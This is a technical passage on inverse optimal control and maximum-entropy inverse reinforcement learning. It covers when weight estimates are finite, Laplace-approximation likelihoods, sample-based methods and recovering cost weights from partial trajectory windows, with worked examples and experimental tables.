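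Now suppose the observer sees only one draw, u = 0.9. A Gaussian centred on 0.9 fits best, and narrowing it always improves the fit because its density at 0.9 grows without limit. The likelihood therefore has no maximum and keeps rising as the weights go from 9 and 1 to 90 and 10, then to 900 and 100. Fitting this one draw gives a ratio of 9 to 1, when the true ratio is 3 to 1, and an infinite scale.

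The ratio is also unreliable. About 24% of draws exceed 1, which makes the suggested weight on u² negative. If the observer knew that the weights added up to 4, one draw of 0.9 would give a finite estimate of 3.6 for w₁, but with a standard error of 1.4.

A second draw under the same conditions gives an estimate of the spread. With draws of 0.9 and 0.4, the fitted mean is 0.65 and the fitted variance is 0.0625, so the estimated weights are 5.2 and 2.8. Any two different draws give finite weights, but the estimates are often very poor. When the two draws are close together, the fitted Gaussian is too narrow and the estimated weights are too large. In about a third of cases, the estimated sum of the weights is more than ten times the true sum.

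### When a finite estimate exists

The same problem can occur in any exponential family, meaning any model whose log-probability is linear in its parameters apart from a normalising term. At a finite maximum of the likelihood, the expected features must equal the observed ones. The expected features are an average over all possible trajectories, each with positive probability, so they lie strictly inside the set of attainable averages (the convex hull of the possible feature totals). If the observed features lie on the edge of that set, no finite weights can make the two equal.

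*On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (Fienberg, Rinaldo and Zhou, 2009) states that, for discrete data, a finite estimate exists exactly when the observed features are in the interior. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) gives an equivalent condition that also covers continuous data. If the observed features are on the edge, the likelihood keeps increasing along some direction in the space of weights.

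The observed features are on the edge, and the maximum-entropy estimate is therefore infinite, exactly when the observed trajectory is globally optimal for some weights that do not give all trajectories the same cost. A perfectly optimal run, which is the ideal input for the methods based on exact optimality, therefore has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

In the route example, the attainable averages form a triangle with corners at A, B and C, and D lies inside. If the driver takes B once, the probability of B approaches 1 as the weights grow in any fixed ratio between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, the same ratios that make B the unique best route. If the driver takes D, which is worse than B in both miles and turns, the estimate is finite. Both weights are estimated as zero, because D has exactly the average miles and turns of the four routes.

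The shape of the edge determines how much the observer learns about the ratio. When an agent chooses from a short list, the edge typically has corners, such as B, and each corner is optimal for a range of ratios. In the one-action example, the edge is a smooth curve, so each point on it is optimal for a single ratio.

Every possible draw in that example is optimal for some weights, because there is only one input and the ratio can be chosen to fit it. With d features, there are only d − 1 ratios to adjust, so a single random trajectory with at least d continuous inputs usually isn't exactly optimal for any weights, and so gives a finite estimate.

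The three-step run that started at 13, with inputs −8, −3 and −1, is exactly optimal for equal weights, so with β = 1 its likelihood increases without limit as both weights grow together. If the last input were −2 instead, the totals would be 29 for x² and 77 for u². No weights make that run optimal, and the estimated weights are finite, about 0.80 for x² and 0.75 for u².

For linear dynamics and quadratic features, there is a formula for the scale. Fix the ratio of the weights and start from some reference weights in that ratio. Let the excess be the amount by which the observed trajectory's cost, under those weights, exceeds the lowest possible cost, and let N be the number of inputs. The likelihood is greatest when the reference weights are multiplied by

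βN / (2 × excess)

The run with the altered last input has an excess of 2 when both weights are 1, so the best multiplier for equal weights is 3/4. As the excess approaches zero, the multiplier goes to infinity. An agent that happens to act unusually well in a short record will therefore seem to have much larger weights than it has.

Geyer describes cases where the estimate is infinite but a standard fitting program stops at large finite values, sometimes without a warning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid infinite estimates by assuming that the weights lie in a ball. But for an exactly optimal trajectory, the minimum is on the surface of the ball, so the estimated scale depends more on the assumed radius than on the data.

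Geyer suggests reporting how small the parameter could plausibly be. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two routes that differ only by one mile, and always takes the shorter one. After ten trips, the 95% lower limit for the weight on miles is 1.05 (with β = 1). After one trip it is −2.94, so we can't rule out that the driver prefers extra miles.

### Information along one long path

One trajectory contains many choices that all depend on the same weights. The Fisher information measures how much data reveal about a parameter, and here it equals H/β. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, note that the information in a trajectory is a sum over its time steps and generally grows at least in proportion to its length. With m trajectories of length T, the squared error can then fall as 1/(mT)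 instead of 1/m. This requires enough excitation to keep the information per step from fading away in any direction.

A maximum-entropy agent provides some of this excitation itself. If the agent in the running example has weights of 1 and 1 and is far from the end of its horizon, its input is −0.618 times the state plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.191β. The noise keeps pushing the state away from zero, so the state continues to vary, with a long-run variance of 0.224β. Under an exactly optimal agent, the state would settle at zero and later observations would add no information about the weights.

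Each correction is another noisy observation of the factor 0.618, from which the observer can calculate the ratio of the weights. After N steps, the standard error of the ratio is about 5.4/√N, or 0.54 after 100 steps and 0.054 after 10,000. The temperature doesn't affect this error because it scales the noise in the inputs and the variation of the state equally. The size of the noise also gives the scale of the weights. If the ratio is known, the relative error in the scale is about √(2/N), or 14% after 100 steps.

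A large initial displacement gives much more information than these small fluctuations. If β = 0.01 and the agent starts at 1, its return to zero provides about as much information on the ratio as 520 later steps.

Guarantees for a single long trajectory need further assumptions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) assumes ergodicity, meaning that averages over one infinitely long trajectory equal the system's long-run averages. Feature averages from one trajectory then converge to the values the observer needs to match, but this convergence gives no error bound for a finite trajectory. Shekhtman and colleagues explain that the usual finite-time results rely on mixing, where the system's dependence on its past decays at a known rate. The effective number of observations is then the trajectory's length divided by the mixing time,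 and the bounds apply only after an initial period. Some behaviour, such as a periodic walking gait, never mixes. The method of Shekhtman and colleagues does not require mixing, but it needs many independent trajectories.

Random behaviour can also reveal weights that the optimal path leaves undetermined. For linear dynamics and quadratic features, the entries of the weight Hessian are

Hᵢⱼ = sᵢᵀK⁻¹sⱼ + (β/2)·tr(K⁻¹AᵢK⁻¹Aⱼ)

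Here sᵢ is column i of the matrix S for the optimal path, Aᵢ contains the second derivatives of feature i's total with respect to the inputs, and K, the action Hessian, contains the same derivatives for the whole cost. The first term has the same kernel as S, so it contains only information from the optimal path. The second term comes from the agent's random departures from that path and disappears as β goes to zero.

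The example of the object on a line requires the second term. When the object starts at position 1 with velocity 0 and the horizon is two steps, the optimal path is the same for all weights (1, 2c, c, 1) with c ≥ 0. A maximum-entropy agent deviates from that path, and a larger c makes it keep x1(3), the position one step after the end, closer to zero. If the true c is 0, each run provides Fisher information of 4.5 about c. The standard error after n runs is then about 0.47/√n when n is large, so even 100 runs determine c only to within about 0.05.

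The figure of 4.5 is the same at every positive temperature. A cooler agent makes smaller departures, but a departure of a given size is stronger evidence about its weights. However, the observer must be able to measure these departures. At β = 0.0001, x1(3) typically differs from zero by only 0.012, and measurement errors of that size would hide most of the evidence about c.

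## Curvature of the cost along the observed path

The last formula for the weight Hessian H also contained the action Hessian K, and the two are easy to confuse. K has one row for each input in the run and describes how steeply the total cost rises when the agent departs from the path. H has one row for each feature and describes how quickly the likelihood falls when the observer changes the weights.

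A path can sit at a sharp minimum and still leave the weights undetermined. For the object that starts at position 1 with velocity 0, with a horizon of two steps and weights (1, 2c, c, 1), the action Hessian is:

| | u(1) | u(2) |
|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 4 + 8c | 4c |
| u(2) | 4c | 2 + 2c |

This matrix is positive definite for every c ≥ 0, so the path is always a strict minimum, but it is the same path for all those values of c. One Hessian can also grow while the other shrinks. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies K by 10 and divides the two terms of H by 10 and 100.

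K is nevertheless useful for estimating weights, because it makes the maximum-entropy likelihood much easier to compute.

### A likelihood that needs only one path

The likelihood is difficult to compute because Z(w) integrates over every trajectory the agent could have taken. Computing Z(w) usually means solving for the agent's complete policy, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids this with the Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution around the observed path as a Gaussian.

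With known deterministic dynamics, the inputs determine the states, so the total cost is a function of the inputs alone. Let u be the list of all N observed input values and d a change to them. To second order,

J(u + d) ≈ J(u) + gᵀd + ½·dᵀKd

where g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the inputs. Substituting this into Z gives a factor exp(−J(u)/β), which cancels the same factor in the numerator of the likelihood. What remains is a Gaussian integral over d:

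∫ exp(−(gᵀd + ½·dᵀKd)/β) = (2πβ)^(N/2) · |K|^(−1/2) · exp(gᵀK⁻¹g/(2β))

Here |K| is the determinant of K, and the integral is finite only if K is positive definite. The probability density of the observed inputs is one over this integral, so

log p(u | w) ≈ −gᵀK⁻¹g/(2β) + ½·log|K| − (N/2)·log(2πβ)

Levine and Koltun write the same formula for rewards, with β = 1 and the signs of g and K reversed.

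The first term measures how far the run is from a nearby minimum. Under the quadratic approximation, that minimum is at d = −K⁻¹g, and moving there would reduce the cost by ½·gᵀK⁻¹g, the run's excess cost. Residual methods minimise the size of g, which is a rate of change of cost, and weighting it by K⁻¹ turns it into an amount of cost. In the run from 13 with inputs −8, −3 and −2, equal weights of 1 give the gradient (−2, −2, −4). The formula gives a minimum at inputs −8, −3 and −1 and an excess cost of 2. Both are correct because the expansion is exact for linear dynamics and quadratic features.

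The log-determinant is larger when the minimum is sharper. An agent with a sharply curved cost rarely strays far from it, so the density near the minimum is high.

The calculation uses only derivatives at the observed path, so a better path elsewhere does not affect it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Under the exact model, the poor route would be evidence that the driver cares little about cost.

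A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent chooses one number u, and the only feature is the smaller of u² + 1 and (u − 5)². The feature has a local minimum of 1 at u = 0 and a global minimum of 0 at u = 5. If the agent chooses 0.1 and β = 1, the exact likelihood is greatest at a weight of about 0.7, because the agent missed the global minimum. The local approximation gives a weight of 50, because the choice is very close to the local minimum. The weight of 50 is more sensible if the agent only searches locally. If the agent considers all its options, the approximation discards information, as Levine and Koltun acknowledge.

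To calculate g and K, the observer needs to know how each input affects later states. Let G(t, k) be the derivative of x(t) with respect to u(k). It is zero for t < k, and the chain rule gives the rest:

G(k, k) = B(k) and G(t, k) = A(t−1)·G(t−1, k) for t > k

Levine and Koltun note in an erratum that the indices in the printed paper's version of this recursion are wrong. An implementation based on the paper needs the corrected order, in which an input affects the state at its own step and at later steps, but not at earlier ones.

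K also contains a term from the curvature of the dynamics. Levine and Koltun drop it in their fast version, which makes the computing time grow linearly with the length of the trajectory instead of cubically. The term is zero for linear dynamics, but for nonlinear dynamics it can be nonzero even on an optimal path, so dropping it could make a saddle point look like a minimum, or a minimum look like a saddle point. In Levine and Koltun's experiments, the versions with and without the term gave similar results.

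### Scale and ratios

For a weighted sum of features, both terms depend on the weights in a simple way:

g = S·w and K = w₁A₁ + … + wᵣAᵣ

Here S is the matrix from the optimality equations, and Aᵢ contains the second derivatives of feature i's total with respect to the inputs. The observer can calculate these matrices once, before trying any weights. The negative log-likelihood is convex over the weights that make K positive definite, so a search within that region can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

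If the likelihood has a finite maximum, that maximum is unique unless some nonzero change v in the weights affects neither g nor K. This can happen when the cost includes a penalty that applies only within a certain distance of an obstacle. If the observed path never comes that close, the penalty has zero gradient and curvature along the path, so the local likelihood contains no information about the penalty's weight.

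Multiplying all the weights by s multiplies both g and K by s. The log-likelihood becomes

−s·gᵀK⁻¹g/(2β) + (N/2)·log s + constant

When g is exactly zero, this increases without limit as s grows, as it did for the single draw in the one-action example. When g isn't zero, the best multiplier is

s = βN / (gᵀK⁻¹g)

This is the earlier scale formula, since gᵀK⁻¹g is twice the excess cost, but it now applies approximately to nonlinear systems too.

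In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) derive a formula of the same form for a person who pushes a robot arm to correct its movement. To estimate how closely the person's behaviour follows the assumed cost, they divide the number of input dimensions by twice the cost of the person's unnecessary effort.

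This estimate tends to be too high for short runs. With quadratic costs and a known ratio of weights, the estimated scale from N > 2 inputs is on average N/(N − 2) times the true one. The average is about 2% too high for 100 inputs, three times the true scale for three inputs, and infinite for one or two.

Substituting the best scale back into the likelihood leaves a rule for choosing the ratios, which is to maximise

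|K|^(1/N) / excess cost

The numerator is the average curvature, computed as the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of K. The best ratios don't always give the smallest excess, because weights with twice the excess fit better if they more than double the average curvature.

### When several weights give a zero gradient

If several independent weight vectors make the gradient exactly zero, only the log-determinant can distinguish them. For the object that starts at position 1, K has determinant 8 + 24c. The gradient is zero for every c, so the likelihood keeps increasing as c grows if the weights on x1² and u² stay at 1.

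That result depends on how the observer fixes the scale of the weights. The likelihood can't determine the scale here because it also increases without limit as all the weights grow. The table shows the value of c that maximises the determinant under three scaling conventions.

| What the observer holds fixed | Chosen c |
|---|---|
| Weight on u² | None, larger is always better |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.38 |
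| Sum of the weights | 0 |

The choice of c therefore comes from the convention, since the recorded path is the same in every row.

Measuring curvature by the trace instead of the determinant can also reverse the answer. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the trace of a Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, to break ties between rewards. That Hessian is taken with respect to policy parameters, but applying the same idea to K would mean choosing the positive semidefinite K with the largest trace. With the weights summing to 1, the trace selects (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0), which contains only the shaping term, while the determinant selects (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), which excludes the shaping term.

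Whether the log-determinant counts as evidence depends on how the agent behaves. An exactly optimal agent would produce this path for every c ≥ 0, so any preference among those values comes from assuming randomness that the agent doesn't have. If the agent follows the maximum-entropy model with known scale, the log-determinant is valid but weak evidence about c. With the weights on x1² and u² known to be 1, the density of the optimal path is twice as high under c = 1 as under c = 0.

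Such an agent would also stray from the optimal path, so the gradient term would reappear. Suppose the true c is 0 and the observer compares it with c = 1. The log-determinant adds 0.69 to the log-likelihood of c = 1, but the gradient term subtracts 1.5 on average. Many runs taken together would therefore favour the true value, although about half of single runs would favour c = 1.

### Keeping the curvature positive

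Levine and Koltun point out that the log-determinant is undefined when the determinant of K is not positive. But a positive determinant doesn't prove that the path is at a minimum, because two negative eigenvalues multiply to a positive number.

The earlier saddle point is an example. That run started at 1, had inputs 0, −1 and −1, and satisfied the optimality equations for the weights (−1, 1) and (1, −1) on x² and u². For (−1, 1), K has one negative eigenvalue and a determinant of −8, so the formula rejects these weights. For (1, −1), K has two negative eigenvalues and a determinant of 8. A program that checked only the determinant would accept these weights, so the observer has to check that every eigenvalue is positive. With that condition and β = 1, the approximation gives weights of about 0.36 on x² and 0.53 on u², under which the run is a poor attempt to reach zero.

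A search for the weights therefore needs a starting point where K is positive definite, which may be hard to find. Levine and Koltun add an artificial cost feature whose gradient is zero and whose second derivatives form the identity matrix. This feature adds the same amount to every eigenvalue of K. They double its weight until K is positive definite for every example, then gradually reduce the weight to zero with an augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of problems with an adjustable penalty. Reducing the weight too quickly can make K nearly singular and the calculation unstable.

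The artificial feature behaves like half the squared distance from the observed inputs, so if its weight were optimized freely, increasing it would always improve the likelihood. The other weights are therefore meaningful only if the artificial feature's final weight is zero.

The log-determinant also prevents the search from returning all-zero weights, since it falls to minus infinity as K approaches zero. Englert, Vien and Toussaint, in *Inverse KKT*, describe it as a regulariser for this reason. Their method drops the log-determinant, requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, and minimises the squared residual of the optimality conditions. This is a quadratic program, which is quick to solve. The method can also handle constraints such as contact between a robot's hand and a door.

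### Experiments with the local approximation

Levine and Koltun tested their method on a point moving across a plane and on simulated robot arms. In both tasks the true reward had a peak surrounded by four pits, and a penalty on the squared size of each action. The learner received 25 bell-shaped features on a grid, plus the action penalty. To score the learned weights, they found the globally best paths under those weights from 32 new starting states, and measured how much less true reward these paths earned than the best possible ones.

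The tests on the plane used both globally and locally optimal examples, and each was repeated eight times. The local method converged to the correct policy with either kind. The original maximum-entropy method, which had to divide the states and actions into a grid, did not converge to that policy with locally optimal examples. It also became intractable for arms with more than two joints, while the local method's computing time grew moderately and the quality of its rewards stayed about the same.

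They also fitted a version with a nonlinear reward to sixteen 13-second recordings of people driving in a simulator in three styles. They then compared the resulting behaviour with human drives that they had not used for fitting:

| Style | Speed, learned / human (km/h) | Seconds close behind, learned / human | Seconds close in front, learned / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
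| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgating | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

"Close" means within two car lengths of another car. The learned styles differ clearly from one another and mostly resemble the human ones, although the learned tailgater drives noticeably more slowly than the human one. These results show that the method can learn useful rewards from locally optimal behaviour. They don't test whether one trajectory identifies the weights, because the scores measure the behaviour the rewards produce and the experiments generally used several examples.

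Later researchers adapted the local approach to other settings. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses the Laplace approximation for several interacting agents. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (2023) handles agents with imperfect perception. For each set of weights it tries, its method computes a locally optimal control law only once, around the observed trajectory. The observer doesn't see the inputs, so the method first estimates them from the states.

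### Comparing the path with a few alternatives

The main alternative to a local expansion is to approximate Z with a sample of trajectories, as *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) does to learn costs for robots. Samples can contain information that derivatives don't. For example, if a demonstration stays well away from an obstacle, a sampled path through the obstacle shows that the agent didn't take a shorter route, so the obstacle's weight can't be too small.

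Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, try to learn from very few samples by choosing them carefully. Their method starts with small weights and computes the best trajectory for them with an optimal-control solver. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find a change in the weights that makes the demonstration more probable relative to the trajectories computed so far.
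2. Solve the forward problem with the new weights.
3. Accept the change if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in cost or in total features. Otherwise, divide the change by four and try again, up to ten times.

The method keeps the weights nonnegative and can add penalties that discourage large changes. It also gives each earlier trajectory a factor that depends on its probability under the current weights. These factors follow from rewriting the ordinary likelihood in terms of a change in the weights, though the paper presents them as a way to adjust each trajectory's influence. The more important innovations are the solver-generated samples and the test for accepting a step.

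For short runs, the researchers also compare the later parts of trajectories. This is harder to justify, because two trajectories are usually in different states by then. A trajectory that incurred a higher cost early on to get closer to the goal may have a lower cost in its later part than the demonstration does, even under the true weights.

The method was compared with PI²-IRL and IS-IRL, which sample trajectories near the demonstration. The demonstrations were perfect solutions for known weights. The tasks were to move a point around obstacles and to move a simulated seven-joint robot arm around four boxes. The table gives the cost of each method's trajectory under the true weights, in units of 10,000. An asterisk means the trajectory did not reach the target.

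| Task | Best possible | Mehrdad and colleagues | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 obstacle | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 1.803 |
| Point, 4 obstacles | 0.509 | 0.606 | 6.011* | 6.389* |
| Point, 5 obstacles | 0.497 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 6.094* |
| Arm, same task | 7.607 | 8.635 | 8.949 | 322.703* |
| Arm, new obstacles and goal | 182.584 | 365.221 | 394.249 | 380.166* |

For the arm, the new method took 22 seconds with 14 sampled trajectories, IS-IRL took 51 seconds with 55, and PI²-IRL took 100 seconds with 20. On the point tasks, PI²-IRL was the fastest, but its results were poor.

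The arm's results suggest that the learned weights differ substantially from the true ones. In the original task, the learned trajectory cost 14% more than the best possible one. After the researchers moved the obstacles and the goal, it cost twice as much. The true weights, which they had tuned for the original task, produced a collision in the new task, but the learned weights didn't. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that their method may find smaller, better-balanced weights. That could make the robot more useful, but it isn't evidence that the method recovers the demonstrator's cost.

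The paper doesn't prove that its answer is unique, and it describes the inverse problem as ill-posed because several costs can explain the same movement. The samples are also too few to determine all the weights. The arm has 37 features, but comparing the demonstration with 14 other trajectories gives at most 14 independent differences in total features. At least 23 independent changes to the weights therefore leave this sampled likelihood unchanged.

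In practice, the researchers kept only the latest trajectory at each step. The loss then depends on only one combination of the weights and keeps falling as that combination grows, so penalties or bounds are needed to limit its growth. For the arm, the researchers kept every weight between 0 and 1. The final weights therefore depend partly on these limits and on where the search starts. The test for accepting steps compares solved trajectories with the demonstration, which adds information, but different weights can still pass it equally well.

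The follow-up studies of human reaching let the weights change during the movement. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the average error in the predicted joint angles was 10.4 degrees with one set of seven weights and 5.6 degrees with eight successive sets. Both averages come from the ten trials per posture used for fitting. The error on other trials was about 8 degrees.

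*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a new set of seven weights about every two time steps. With data from 15 people, the average error was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for an earlier method with fixed weights. But two steps of a two-joint arm contain only four inputs, so a single trajectory would supply about four optimality equations for every seven new weights. The paper fits at least three trajectories at a time, which provides more equations, although repeated reaches from the same posture may be too similar to add much independent information.

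## When only part of the trajectory is seen

With a complete trajectory, the observer eliminates the costates by working backwards from the end, where the costate is zero. An observer who sees only part of the trajectory may never see the end. They have only an observation window of l consecutive steps, from step t to step t + l − 1.

Missing the beginning of the trajectory does no harm, because earlier choices affect later ones only through the state, which the observer sees. Missing the end matters more, because inputs inside the observed window also affect states after the window, so the agent chose them partly to reduce costs that the observer never sees.

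The run that started at 13 had inputs −8, −3 and −1 and equal weights on x² and u². If an observer sees only the first two steps, where the states are 5 and 2, and treats them as the whole run, the first input seems to change the sum of x² at a rate of 2·(5 + 2) = 14, when the true rate is 16. It changes the sum of u² at a rate of −16, so the weight on u² comes out as 14/16, or 0.875, times the weight on x². The second input gives a ratio of 4/6, or 0.667. The two estimates disagree, and both are too low because the observer has left out part of each input's benefit, the reduction in x² at the unseen third step.

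### One vector for everything after the window

Costs after the window affect the optimality equations inside it only through λ(t+l), the costate at the window's end. The observer can therefore replace the rest of the run, however long, with the n unknown entries of this vector.

Jin and colleagues show that the equations inside the window are the same whether the agent can finish in any state, must reach a fixed final state or never stops. (On an endless run, each costate is the gradient of the optimal cost-to-go.) The observer therefore doesn't need to know the horizon or the step at which the window began.

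### Building the recovery matrix

Let s = t + l be the first step after the window. Working backwards from s, the observer can write every costate in the window in terms of the weights and λ(s):

λ(k) = M(k)·w + D(k)·λ(s)

M(k) follows the same recursion as for a complete trajectory, but starts from M(s) = 0. D(k) starts from D(s) = I, and the state equation gives the rest:

D(k) = A(k)ᵀ·D(k+1)

Putting this into the input equation leaves m equations per step:

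[φu(k) + B(k)ᵀ·M(k)]·w + B(k)ᵀ·D(k)·λ(s) = 0

Stacking the first brackets for all the steps gives a matrix R₁, and stacking the factors of λ(s) gives R₂. Side by side they form the recovery matrix, R = [R₁ R₂], which has ml rows and r + n columns. R₁ is the matrix S that the observer would get by treating the window as a complete run, and R₂ corrects for the future. For the first two steps of the run from 13, the recovery matrix is:

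| Input | x² | u² | λ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 14 | −16 | 1 |
| u(2) | 4 | −6 | 1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 10w₁ − 10w₂ = 0, so the weights are equal. If both are 1, either row gives λ(3) = 2.

The main theorem concerns the rank of R. If the agent was optimal and the list of features is complete, the true weights and the true costate satisfy the equations, so the rank is at most r + n − 1. If it equals r + n − 1, the kernel is one-dimensional, and the first r entries of any nonzero vector in it are the true weights up to scale. Features the agent doesn't care about get a weight of zero. In the example, r + n − 1 = 2 and R has rank 2.

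### When the rank stays too low

A lower rank usually means that other weights also fit, but not always. The kernel can be larger because the costate is ambiguous while the weights are not. Suppose the agent in the running example chases a target z that moves by a rule of its own, and the features are (x − z)² and u². If the observer includes z in the state, then n = 2 and the theorem asks for rank 3. But no input can affect the target, so the column for its costate contains only zeros and the rank never exceeds 2. Two steps can still determine the weights, through the equation

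w₁·(x(k) − z(k)) = w₂·(u(k+1) − u(k))

The equations determine the weights up to scale exactly when the rank of R minus the rank of R₂ is r − 1. This is equivalent to the theorem's condition whenever R₂ has rank n.

Potential shaping causes a real ambiguity, and seeing only a window of the trajectory makes it worse, because the unknown costate at the window's end can absorb a shaping term's effect there. So if the features can express a shaping term, its weight is undetectable in every window that ends before the run does. For the object on a line with features x1², x1·x2, x2² and u², the weights (0, 2, 1, 0) satisfy all the equations when, at the window's end s, the position costate is −2·x1(s) and the velocity costate is zero.

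The earlier three-step run from position 35 determined all four of these weights, but only because the observer knew the run had ended. Without that knowledge, the same record gives three equations in six unknowns.

### Adding one observation at a time

When a new step s arrives, the observer can update the existing matrix instead of rebuilding it. The observer adds the input equation for step s, with coefficients φu(s) and B(s)ᵀ, as new rows at the bottom, and replaces the old unknown costate with the next one using λ(s) = φx(s)·w + A(s)ᵀ·λ(s+1).

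For the run from 13, the third step has state 1 and input −1. The first operation adds the row (0, −2, 1), and the second adds twice the last column to the first. The result is:

| Input | x² | u² | λ(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 16 | −16 | 1 |
| u(2) | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| u(3) | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The first two columns now match the matrix S for the complete run. The rank is still 2, as it must be when the agent is optimal and the list of features is complete.

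Jin and colleagues prove that the rank cannot fall when a new step is added, provided A(s) is invertible. Adding rows never lowers a matrix's rank, and an invertible A(s) makes the change from one costate to the next reversible. If the third state had no influence on anything after it, A(3) would be 0. The last column of the table would then be zero and the rank would fall from 2 to 1, although the other columns would still determine the weights. This rarely matters for physical systems. Qu, He and Duan (2023) point out in *Observation-based Optimal Control Law Learning with LQR Reconstruction* that a continuous linear system sampled at regular intervals always has an invertible A.

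### How long a window must be

A matrix with ml rows can't have a rank above ml. To reach rank r + n − 1, the window must therefore contain at least

(r + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up

Each irrelevant feature on the list raises this minimum by 1/m of a step before rounding. For the running example, the formula gives (2 + 1 − 1)/1 = 2, and two steps were enough. One step gives only one equation in the two weights and the costate, so any positive ratio of weights fits it with a suitable costate. The calculation from the factor g needed only one input because the observer knew that the horizon was very long, which fixes the costate once the weights are given.

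The object on a line has two state variables and one input, so with the features x1², x2² and u² the minimum is four steps. Eliminating both costates leaves

w₁·x1(k) − w₂·u(k) + w₃·[u(k+1) − 2u(k) + u(k−1)] = 0

Each equation involves three consecutive inputs, so a window of l steps gives l − 2 equations for the weights. In the run from position 36, the first four steps give

72w₁ − 6w₂ − 37w₃ = 0

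252w₁ − 66w₂ − 47w₃ = 0

Only multiples of the true weights, (4, 11, 6), satisfy both. No window is long enough on the run from position 16, which follows a single mode, so the length given by the formula is necessary but not sufficient.

The observer can start anywhere in the trajectory and add steps until the rank reaches r + n − 1. Jin and colleagues call the number of steps needed the minimal required observation length. It depends on the features and on where the observation starts.

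### A linear-quadratic test

In *Inverse optimal control from incomplete trajectory observations* (2021), the journal version of the work, Jin, Kulić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with two states, one input and a horizon of 50 steps. The true weights on x1², x2² and u² were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, they applied the method of Englert and colleagues to the same windows. That method was designed for complete trajectories, so it did not account for what came after each window. The table gives the number of steps each method needed to recover the weights.

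| First step of window | Recovery matrix | Ignoring the future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 4 | 30 |
| 2 | About 4 | 48 (end of run) |
| 40 | About 4 | 10 (end of run) |

Four steps is the theoretical minimum for this problem. Starting two steps later makes a surprisingly large difference to the method that ignores the future, probably because the controlled system has a slow mode, which is multiplied by 0.87 at each step, and a fast mode, which is multiplied by 0.15. When the end of the run is far away, separating three weights requires both modes. The fast part of x1 starts at about half the size of the slow part, but after two steps it is less than 2% of the slow part's size. The error from ignoring the future can then easily outweigh the little information the fast mode still provides.

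For the same system with an infinite horizon, the recovery matrix found the weights from four steps of a window that began at step 8. By then the fast part of x1 was less than a millionth of the slow part. A noise-free simulation can still detect a part that small, but a real sensor almost certainly couldn't, so this result calls for caution.

Adding an irrelevant feature, u³, raises the minimum to five steps. A window starting at step 5 reached the required rank. With a start at step 28, the rank stalled while the window grew from five to eight steps, and with a start at step 30, it stalled at five and six steps. Both stalls ended near step 37 of the run, so the missing information may have appeared when the agent's gains started to change as the horizon approached. When the extra feature was 2u², the rank never reached the required value, as expected with a redundant feature.

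### A robot arm with measurement noise

The second test used a simulated two-joint arm that moved from one resting posture to another in 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The cost was a weighted sum of the two squared torques and their product, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With four state variables and two inputs, the minimum window is three steps.

Noise makes it impossible to test the rank directly, because even a tiny error usually gives the matrix full rank. Jin and colleagues instead look at its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. With perfect data and a long enough window, exactly one singular value is zero. They divide the second-smallest singular value by the smallest and lengthen the window until the ratio reaches a threshold, here 45. They then find the weights by least squares, constraining them to sum to 1.

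They started a window at almost every step of the run. In this table, the error is the distance between the estimated and true weights after the best rescaling, as a percentage of the length of the true weight vector:

| Standard deviation of noise | Average window (steps) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 0.04% |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 0.40% |
| 0.001 | 12.6 | 0.81% |
| 0.01 | 33.8 | 0.85% |
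| 0.1 | 70.0 | 0.71% |

The error hardly changes over the last three rows because the method uses more data when the noise is higher. The averages include only windows that produced a successful estimate, so they overstate how well the method would work for someone with one fixed window. At the highest noise level, a 70-step window fits into the run only if it starts in the first third.

With noise of 0.01, windows near the beginning and end of the movement could be shorter than those in the middle. The researchers suggest that the middle is smoother and therefore less informative.

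In another experiment, they kept the noise at 0.001 and added irrelevant features, such as cubes and fourth powers of the torques:

| Features on the list | Theoretical minimum (steps) | Average window (steps) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.2 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 4 | 14.7 | 0.97% |
| 7 | 5 | 25.7 | 0.87% |
| 9 | 6 | 36.0 | 0.86% |
| 12 | 8 | 45.5 | 0.91% |

As features are added, the average window grows much faster than the theoretical minimum. With 12 features it is nearly six times the minimum, so an observer who includes many candidate features to be safe has to see much more of the trajectory. The first row repeats a setting from the noise experiment, but the average error is 0.42% here and was 0.81% there, so small differences between errors in these tables probably mean little.

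Raising the threshold above 45 lengthened the windows and reduced the error, but beyond about 200 the improvement was slight.

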